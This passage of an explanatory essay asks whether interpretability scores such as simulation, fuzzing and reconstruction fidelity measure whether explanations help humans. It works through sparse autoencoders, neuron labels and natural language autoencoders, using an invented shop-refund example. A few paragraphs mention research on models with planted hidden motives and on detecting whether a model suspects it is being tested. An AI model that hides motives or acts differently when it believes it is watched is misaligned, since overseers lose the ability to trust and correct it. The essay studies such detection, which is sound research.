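# Does reconstruction fidelity measure whether an explanation helps a human?

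## What an explanation of a model's internals describes, and what it means for it to help

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers can write down every arithmetic operation inside it, but they usually cannot tell why those operations lead to one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find out why. Some of this research now produces explanations in plain English. These are phrases or short paragraphs, usually written by another language model, that describe what happens inside the model being studied.

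Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation of a model's internals good. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) counts as an explanation any information that helps a user understand why a model decides as it does. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a method for turning a model's internal numbers into text, judges an explanation by how closely a program can rebuild the original numbers from it. This closeness is called reconstruction fidelity, and measuring it doesn't involve a human reader. The two definitions would be interchangeable if whatever lets a program rebuild the numbers also helped a person, and whether it does is an empirical question.

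### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A token's place in the text is its token position, and a layer and a position together identify one activation, such as "layer 8, position 5". Each activation depends on what the layer below computed for the same token and the tokens before it, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

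The version of GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) has 12 layers, and each activation consists of 768 numbers. A ten-token sentence produces 120 activations, or 92,160 numbers, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. It computes one number per token from its inputs, and it is active when that number is high. Explaining a model neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The usual account is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each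 neuron takes part in many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It first converts an activation into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry belongs to one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction, itself a list as long as the activation. The autoencoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

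x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on this token, and b is a constant. Training pushes x̂ towards the true activation while keeping the number of active features small. The GPT-2 autoencoders have about 32,000 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues built three far larger ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

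This training doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. Templeton and colleagues write that the loss, the quantity training minimizes, "is only a proxy for what we actually care about". Doubt about reconstruction is therefore older than the methods that rebuild activations from English. Someone has to check separately whether the features are intelligible. For the small model, Anthropic had a person rate the intelligibility of neurons and features without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher.

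### Labels and descriptions

People attach two kinds of text to these objects. A label is a short phrase for what one neuron or feature responds to across many texts. A description is free text about what one activation contains at one point in one text. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between global interpretability, knowing which patterns hold in general, and local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a particular decision.

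In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to answer its customers. On 20 May, a customer writes, "The kettle I bought on 3/5 arrived cracked. I would like my money back." The shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase. The customer bought the kettle on 3 May and should get a refund, but the model refuses.

An engineer looking into the refusal might have the label *dates written in figures* for a feature that is active at the date. The feature is also active on invoices, birth certificates and newspaper mastheads, so the label has to fit those too. The engineer might also have a description of the activation at the message's final full stop: *A complaint to a shop about a cracked kettle. The purchase date is 5 March, so the refund period is over. A polite refusal comes next.* This description has to be specific to that activation, which is a single list of numbers.

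Labels and descriptions go wrong in different ways. A label usually fails because it fits only some of the activations it is taken to describe. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but which also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Naming the feature after the bridge is misleading about its ordinary behavior, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active, according to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*.

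*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a neuron's label is true. The first is that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the labeled concept and on no others. The second is that the neuron causally carries the concept, so interfering with the neuron changes what the model does with the concept. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons did badly by both standards, even the labels with the highest confidence. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledges that such labels describe what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next. Better labels of the same type would still have this limit.

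A description makes several claims at once, and some can be right while others are invented. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one turning an activation into text and the other turning the text back into an activation. They applied theirs to Claude Opus 4.6 at the point where it had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, which later experiments supported, but it also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Calling that description true or false as a whole makes little sense, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines faithfulness claim by claim.

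### Information, truth and help

We can judge a description of an activation by whether it carries enough information to pick out that activation from others, whether its claims are true, and whether reading it helps someone do a task better, such as predicting the model's next answer or finding out why it refused a refund. These criteria are easy to confuse because a good explanation would meet all of them.

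The shop case shows the difference between them. Suppose the model refused the refund because it read 3/5 the American way, as 5 March, and the 76 days since then exceed the refund period. The engineer can already see the message and the refusal on the screen. The engineer might get any of the following four descriptions.

| Description | Enough to pick out the activation? | True? | Does the engineer find the fault? |
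|---|---|---|---|
| "A short, plain complaint to a shop about a cracked toaster bought on 3/5. The writer wants the money back." | Very nearly | No, it was a kettle | No |
| "A customer is writing to a shop." | No | Yes | No |
| "The model treats the purchase date as 5 March." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The customer lives in Chicago." | No | No, the customer lives in Leeds | Quite possibly |

The toaster description would probably score well on reconstruction. Kettles and toasters turn up in similar complaints, so swapping one for the other should change the rebuilt activation only a little, and everything else in the text is right. But it is useless to the engineer, who can read the message. The 5 March description would reconstruct the activation poorly because it omits the kettle, the complaint and the tone, which make up much of what the activation contains. Yet it states the fault in nine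 words. The description that mentions Chicago might lead a sharp engineer to think of American date formats. That would be luck, which is no basis for a method, but a test that only counted faults found would give the description full credit.

How much an explanation helps depends on who reads it and what they already have. The useful measure is uplift, or how much better the reader does with the explanation than with the same material alone.

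*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and represents Texas before answering "Austin". That internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". Both descriptions are true and pick out Texas, but only the first shows the reader how the model got from the question to the answer. Šekrst and Geld admit that the example is idealized, since a real activation holds much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well.

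There is also some evidence that, in practice, a description can carry information about an activation without being true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the half of an NLA that turns text into activations as a judge. It ranked an activation's own description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent alternative with one claim falsified, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to tell from guessing. The experiment also assumed that the NLA's own description was true, which the white jacket example gives reason to doubt.

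### Why truth has no answer key

Denamganaï separates truths about the text the model read, truths about the activation itself, and truths about the whole process leading to the output, including anything the model plans or intends. In the shop case, these are respectively that the complaint concerns a kettle, that the activation encodes the date as 5 March, and that the model refuses because of the date. Anyone can check the first against the message, but there is no document to check the other two against. Anthropic says it scores explanations by reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can compare an explanation with it directly.

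A claim can also be true of the model even when the text doesn't support it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions that presented the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt gave no good grounds for this claim, so someone checking it against the prompt alone would have marked it as an error. But it looks correct as a claim about how the model represented the user. It was also the most useful claim, because it led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

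Researchers can partly check whether an explanation is correct. They can train a model to have a hidden motive and then see whether an investigator finds it. They can also change the model's internals and see how its output changes. In the Dallas example, researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted a California one, and the model answered "Sacramento". With the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned the edit into a change in the activation. When they made that change strong enough, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit" and most often ended it on "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were garbled.

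Descriptions of a model's beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, and they accept that its true belief is unobservable. So they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, which should lower any suspicion. Across eleven evaluations, signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed level, though several of the differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld reply, correctly, that an activation that only registered the artificial style of a prompt would behave the same way. The experiment shows that something in the activation varies with the prompt's realism, but it need not be a belief. Šekrst and Geld add that checks against a known answer are unavailable where they matter most, because nobody has planted an answer in a deployed model suspected of deception. They recommend intervention, which is still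 possible in that case, but it takes work and tests only one claim at a time.

Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps without settling whether it is true. If a reader uses it to predict the model's next answer, they can compare the prediction with the actual answer. They can also check whether a repair based on it stops the wrongful refusals by the shop's system.

### Tests with people and tests without

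Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive. Before anyone had language models explain one another, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how much of the real situation they keep. An application-grounded test has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a system's help. As a baseline, they recommend measuring how well people do with explanations that other people wrote. A human-grounded test still uses people but simplifies the task. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and has to work out what would need to change to get a different one. A functionally grounded test involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

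Researchers test explanations of a model's internals in four ways. The first two, predicting activations from a label and rebuilding an activation from a description, are functionally grounded, because a program interprets the explanation and the score compares the predicted or rebuilt activations with the real ones. The third, using an explanation to predict the model's behavior, is forward simulation, and it is human-grounded if a person makes the predictions. The fourth, finding a fault, is application-grounded if a working engineer looks for a real defect. Looking for a planted defect also counts if experts do it, because Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a simpler or partial version of the real task in this category.

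Who reads the explanation matters as much as the task. If a language model replaces the person, both of those tests become functionally grounded, however realistic the setting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator in an elaborate study of a model with a planted hidden motive. A success there is evidence of what a capable model can do with the descriptions, but an engineer may not be able to do the same.

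Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without human participants most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but also acceptable while a method is still immature. NLAs date from 2026, so the second condition reasonably applies to them. Validating reconstruction fidelity as a proxy would require experiments showing that explanations that reconstruct activations better also help human readers better predict or repair the model.

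## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

If the label *dates written in figures* is right, its feature should be active on "3/5" and inactive on "kettle". A reader who has only the label can guess the activations on a new text, and a program can compare the guesses with the real values. In May 2023, OpenAI automated this test and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other researchers soon used the same procedure on the features of sparse autoencoders.

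### Simulation

GPT-2 XL, the target model, first reads a large body of text while the researchers record how active one neuron is at each token. They show GPT-4 a few excerpts on which the neuron was most active, together with the activations, and GPT-4 writes a label for what the excerpts have in common. GPT-4 then takes a second role, as the simulator. It gets the label and some fresh excerpts without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real values over all the tokens:

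r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron is active on dates, and the fresh excerpt is the order log entry "Ordered on 3/5, delivered Tuesday". If we ignore the comma and count 3/5 as one token, the real activations might be 0, 0, 8, 0, 2. Given the label *dates written in figures*, the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The products in the numerator add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 for the real values and 80 for the simulated ones, so r = 60/√3840, or about 0.97. The label misses the weak activation on "Tuesday", which lowers the score by only about 0.03. The scale of the predictions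 doesn't affect the score, so 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 would get the same result.

The label *numbers* is far too broad, but it also scores 0.97. The date is the only number in the excerpt, so the simulator makes the same predictions with either label. Only another token could distinguish the two labels. If the entry ended with a price, "40", on which the neuron is inactive, the simulator would predict 10 there when given the broad label, and that label's score would drop to 0.56, while the narrow label would still score 0.97.

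### The choice of excerpts

Random excerpts show the neuron's ordinary behavior, but most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activation, which leaves the correlation undefined. Excerpts with very strong activations avoid this problem, but they include few cases where a bad label would predict wrongly.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a class on the method, explains another reason to use them. No short label can fit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and OpenAI wanted to know how well its method would work if someone solved that problem. It therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mixture of the two kinds of excerpt, normally five of each.

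More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's behavior on its top excerpts. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI then looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) in that layer, adjusting the weights to raise the score. These directions averaged 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht. This suggests that many neurons score low because no short label fits them, although a direction chosen for its score will naturally score well.

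Five random excerpts are unlikely to reveal that a label is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled *year 2000 and 2001*. Half of the label is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If "2001" appears in one excerpt per thousand, the mistake would go undetected 99.5% of the time, and the label could get a perfect score.

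Top excerpts also leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off an image classifier's neurons one at a time and measured how the classifier's accuracy and errors changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, out of about 50,000, accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Earlier labeling methods, which used only the top images, missed the dog-like animals.

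### Checks against ablation and human judgment

OpenAI had a more demanding test, called ablation scoring, in which the simulated activations have to stand in for the real ones. The researchers run the target model with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. For comparison, they replace the activations with the neuron's average:

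ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered model's output probabilities and the original's, which measures how much they differ. The score is 1 if the replacement changes nothing, and 0 if the predicted activations are no better than a constant.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. Correlation is reasonable for ranking labels, but the ablation scores are far lower than the correlations. Oikarinen and Weng point out that most of OpenAI's labels had ablation scores very close to 0 on random excerpts. They found the same gap in their image classifier, using a version of the test based on classification loss. Their best labeling method reached an average correlation of 0.377 but an ablation score of only 0.073, and three earlier methods had ablation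 scores of about 0.02 or less. Across all the methods, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation.

Arithmetic explains part of this gap. If predictions have correlation r with the real values and are scaled as well as possible, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the neuron's standard deviation. At r = 0.377 that is 93%, so the error is only about 7% smaller than it would be if one always guessed the average. At r = 0.8, OpenAI's threshold for a good label, 60% of the error remains.

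GPT-4 both wrote the labels and read them, so a label might work because GPT-4 has some association with its wording that a person does not. Oikarinen and Weng argue for using different models in the two roles for this reason. OpenAI addressed this worry by checking the scores against human judgment, and found that people preferred the labels that scored higher.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared simulation scores with human ratings of labels for sparse autoencoder features. People rated how well 81 labels fitted 700 excerpts, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both put the labels in the same order. This agreement is moderate and concerns only how well a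 label fits an excerpt, since the raters did not use the labels for any task. The scale also had no grade for a label that covers too much.

### Detection, fuzzing and intervention

Simulation takes too much compute to run on the millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that, because these features are so rarely active, most of what a label can predict is whether a feature is active at all. They therefore gave a model reader two yes-or-no tests. In detection, the reader uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the reader decides whether they are the tokens that the label describes.

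| Test | What the model reader must judge | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is at each token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active in the excerpt | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.69 | $676 |

The costs are for 100 excerpts per feature with Llama 3.1 70B as the reader. The simulation cost assumes a version that predicts all the tokens in one pass. That version requires access to the reader's internal probabilities, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. Predicting one token at a time costs about $18,700.

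Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than detection does, because both depend on finding the right token. For example, a feature that is active on the full stop at the end of a refund refusal might be labelled *full stops*. This label does well in fuzzing, because the reader accepts the excerpts with a marked full stop and rejects most of the others, but it is nearly useless in detection, because almost every excerpt contains a full stop. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both fuzzing and detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, describes a similar weakness in simulation, in which a simulator with a broad label could mark the word "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation.

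Detection and fuzzing include excerpts on which the feature is inactive, which should penalize such labels. But if these excerpts are chosen at random, few will be near misses, and the "2001" problem returns. Paulo and colleagues say the selection of non-activating examples still needs work.

All these tests measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. In Gemma 2 9B, the same researchers found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple common description, and its label had a detection score of 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5.

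For features like this they devised intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the target model writes a continuation, and they also collect an ordinary continuation of the same prompt. Another model then estimates how probable the label is after reading each one:

S = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

A strong enough intervention could make any feature look clear by forcing the model to write the same thing every time. So the researchers compare features only at equal intervention strength, which they measure by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

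Across features, fuzzing scores and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A low fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no clear meaning, since its effects may be easy to describe. The two scores were for different labels, one written from the texts that activate the feature and the other from the feature's effects, so the correlation doesn't show that a label with a good fuzzing score describes effects badly.

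### Error rates of high-scoring labels

The most direct way to check the simulation score is to look for mistakes in labels that scored well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does this for 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. The researchers tested whether a label covered too much by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, putting each into a sentence, and checking whether the neuron was active. They tested whether it covered too little by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 decide whether the active words fitted the label.

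The 300 neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron labeled *days of the week* was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Another, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not "herself". The labels had a combined precision and recall score of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels assigned to neurons at random, so the real labels carry information. Within this group, though, labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range.

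The precision result is more damaging than the recall result. The test counts any activation above zero, however weak. In the order log, "Tuesday" would count as a complete miss, although it hardly affects the simulation score. Such weak activations may explain some of the poor recall. The same rule raises measured precision, because even the faintest activation counts as a success, yet the neurons still failed to activate on more than a third of the examples.

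The study also tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's behavior. In one task, the model completed "The year after 2023 is". The researchers ran it on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, recorded the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserted them while the model processed the original sentence. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

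They built similar tasks for numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of them, neurons chosen by how well a relevant label scored had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones were active on the relevant words. Part of the problem is that each label describes a single neuron, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Even an accurate label for such a neuron would be of little use to someone who wanted to repair the model.

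### High scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels score badly when the network has learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks' activations. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

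In many settings, the label scores were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. The autoencoders' reconstruction scores, including the share of variance explained, were often similar too. The label scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random input, so the network couldn't represent the word consistently.

This control helps explain the result. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "stop" in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and *the word "stop"* is then a correct label for it. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to be active on one or a few distinct tokens, while features in later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The fuzzing scores did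 not reflect this difference.

So the labels did predict activations as well as their scores indicated, but a high average score is not evidence that the labels reveal something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models than in randomized ones, and they recommend routinely reporting scores for a randomized network as a baseline.

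### Scores without labels

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined how high a score is possible without a label. Chen analyzed 1,001 past fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The activating excerpts are 17 tokens long, and the software usually cuts them so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. Chen therefore tried a rule that accepts an excerpt whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating excerpts, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

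The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were instead in random places, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, and its lead over the language models would not be statistically clear. A second rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on where they are. It reached 96.9% accuracy, because non-activating excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 for activating excerpts.

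OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. The published files list each neuron's five top excerpts first. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five and inactive in the rest, without using the label, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels. GPT-4 was not shown the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used it.

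With a mixture of top and random excerpts, a simulator can still raise its score by telling the two groups apart, even if it can't identify which words matter. Chen calculated that a simulator given only the average activation of each excerpt would score 0.288. A label that conveyed only the topic of the top excerpts could therefore, in principle, outscore GPT-4's more specific labels.

There is good evidence that labels contribute something beyond such cues. Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall at any position. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 on these passages with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015.

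Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the natural passages for 44 of 49 features, though the two sets also differed in length and in their share of activating excerpts. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. With one scorer and 49 features this is limited evidence, but it suggests that researchers can compare labels within one set of excerpts more safely than they can interpret a score on its own. Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule next to every score. Shuffling the labels is also worth doing, though it is an easy test to pass. A label taken from another feature is usually wrong about everything, so the broader label *numbers* would beat it as easily as *dates written in figures* would.

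### People in place of the simulator

The best way to check whether people interpret a label as a language model does is to test it with people. For image models, researchers often pay online workers to judge whether a neuron's label matches the images that activate it most. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall. Workers would accept the label *animals* for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because every top image shows an animal.

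They instead estimate the correlation between people's judgments and the neuron's activations over the whole range of images. Most images activate a given neuron weakly, so a small random sample provides little information about it. They therefore use importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and corrects for the uneven sampling. They also combine several workers' answers statistically, because individual workers make many mistakes.

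Even with three workers and 180 images per neuron, the study's expected error in the correlation was 20–25%. Each pair of neuron and label cost about $2.20. At that price, checking one label for each of 100,000 features would cost $220,000, compared with $588 for detection by a language model. The tasks differ, but the gap explains why almost all published scores come from language models rather than people.

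This kind of study removes the worry that only a machine can make sense of a label. But the workers, like the simulator, predict the activity of one neuron, which is a different task from predicting what the whole model will do.

### What a high score validates

A high simulation score is good evidence that a language model given the label can predict where the neuron or feature is active, on excerpts like those in the test. How well the score generalizes to other text depends mostly on the choice of excerpts. A test of the label *dates written in figures* should include prices, phone numbers and fractions, and weak activations as well as strong ones. If a label still scores well on such a test, and clearly beats any rule that predicts activations without using the label, it probably describes accurately what activates the feature.

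Such a label would give the engineer at the shop a useful start by identifying, among thousands of features, one that is active on the customer's date and that the engineer can experiment on. But imagine a second model that correctly reads 3/5 as 3 May and also has a feature for dates written in figures. The two features could have the same activations on every text. The same label would then get the same score for both, although only one of the models refuses the refund. The fault is in how that model interprets the customer's date, which the label doesn't describe.

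## Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation from it

A description of the activation at the last full stop of the kettle complaint can state how the model interprets the customer's date. The procedure OpenAI used for labels cannot score such a description, because the description implies nothing about other text that a simulator could predict. But a program can try to reconstruct that one activation from the description and measure how close the result is to the original.

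Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA on this idea in May 2026. They credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design in 2023, and Sviatoslav Chalnev with independently building a closely related system.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA starts from three copies of one language model. One stays fixed as the target model and supplies the activations, one becomes the verbalizer, and one becomes the reconstructor.

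The verbalizer's input is a list of numbers, whereas a language model normally takes text. But before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is as long as an activation. The verbalizer therefore gets a fixed prompt with instructions to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and a placeholder token where the vector should be. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, as in ordinary use, without access to the text that the target model was processing.

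Before inserting the activation, the program rescales it to a fixed length. In the NLAs for open models, this length is much greater than a typical embedding's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. They recommend setting the length to roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation came from.

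The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. In most of the NLAs for Claude models, that is about two-thirds of the way through. The program puts the description into a second fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to summarize and stops where the summary would begin. The activation a at the prompt's last token can reflect the whole description. A learned matrix W and a learned constant c then convert it into the reconstruction:

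ĥ = Wa + c

Šekrst and Geld explain why this last step is necessary. The vector a is the state of a model that has just read a prompt containing a description, while the original activation h is the state of a model partway through a different text. The two vectors lie in different regions of the same space, and this step maps one region to the other.

### Loss and fraction of variance explained

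Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the original activations and their reconstructions:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual score compares this with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / V, where V = average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so the score ignores how long the activation was and measures only its direction. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

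‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to write the reward for a description. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for one at right angles to the original and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

Suppose the variance baseline V is 0.8 and an NLA has an FVE of 0.7. The remaining error is 30% of the baseline, so L = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. For a reconstruction of length 1, the cosine is then 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. Other scores convert in the same way:

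| FVE | Squared error | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 53° |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 44° |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 41° |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 33° |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 28° |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 23° |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0° |

With this baseline, a cosine of 0.6 gives an FVE of zero, even though it might look like a partial success. The baseline varies with the model and the texts. With a baseline of 0.5, the same squared error of 0.24 would give an FVE of only 0.52. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore compute the baseline once for each original model and reuse it for all the retrained versions they compare with that model.

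As Šekrst and Geld point out, FVE compares vectors, not claims, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description's claims are true. FVE weights each piece of information by how far it moves the activation, which may have little to do with how much it matters to a reader. Suppose that reading 3/5 as 3 May instead of 5 March would move the activation in the shop case by a squared distance of 0.02. A description that led to a perfect reconstruction except for the date would then lose only 0.02/0.8, or 0.025, of FVE, even though the date is the only part that would explain the refusal to the engineer.

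### The warm start

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, because the copied model has never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

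Claude sees only the text, never the activation. It is asked to list the four or five features a language model would use to predict the next words, ending with the role of the final token. One sample text breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary notes that the next tokens must complete the name of the Joseon dynasty, and that the narrative is moving on to a cabinet meeting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They hoped to limit these biases by using mostly web-like text instead of chats, since it has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

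The warm start, which trains an NLA to imitate summaries of another model's guesses about the text, typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half of what the finished NLAs reach. The summaries' short paragraphs with topic headings persist through the rest of training. The quality of the guesses seems to matter less to the score, since *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports nearly the same reconstruction accuracy from deliberately implausible ones.

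### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

After the warm start, the reconstruction error replaces Claude's summaries as the training signal. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the descriptions to the original activations. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it affects the error only through its choice of words, which is discrete, so it learns by reinforcement. For the open models, the program samples several descriptions of the same activation, gives each the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

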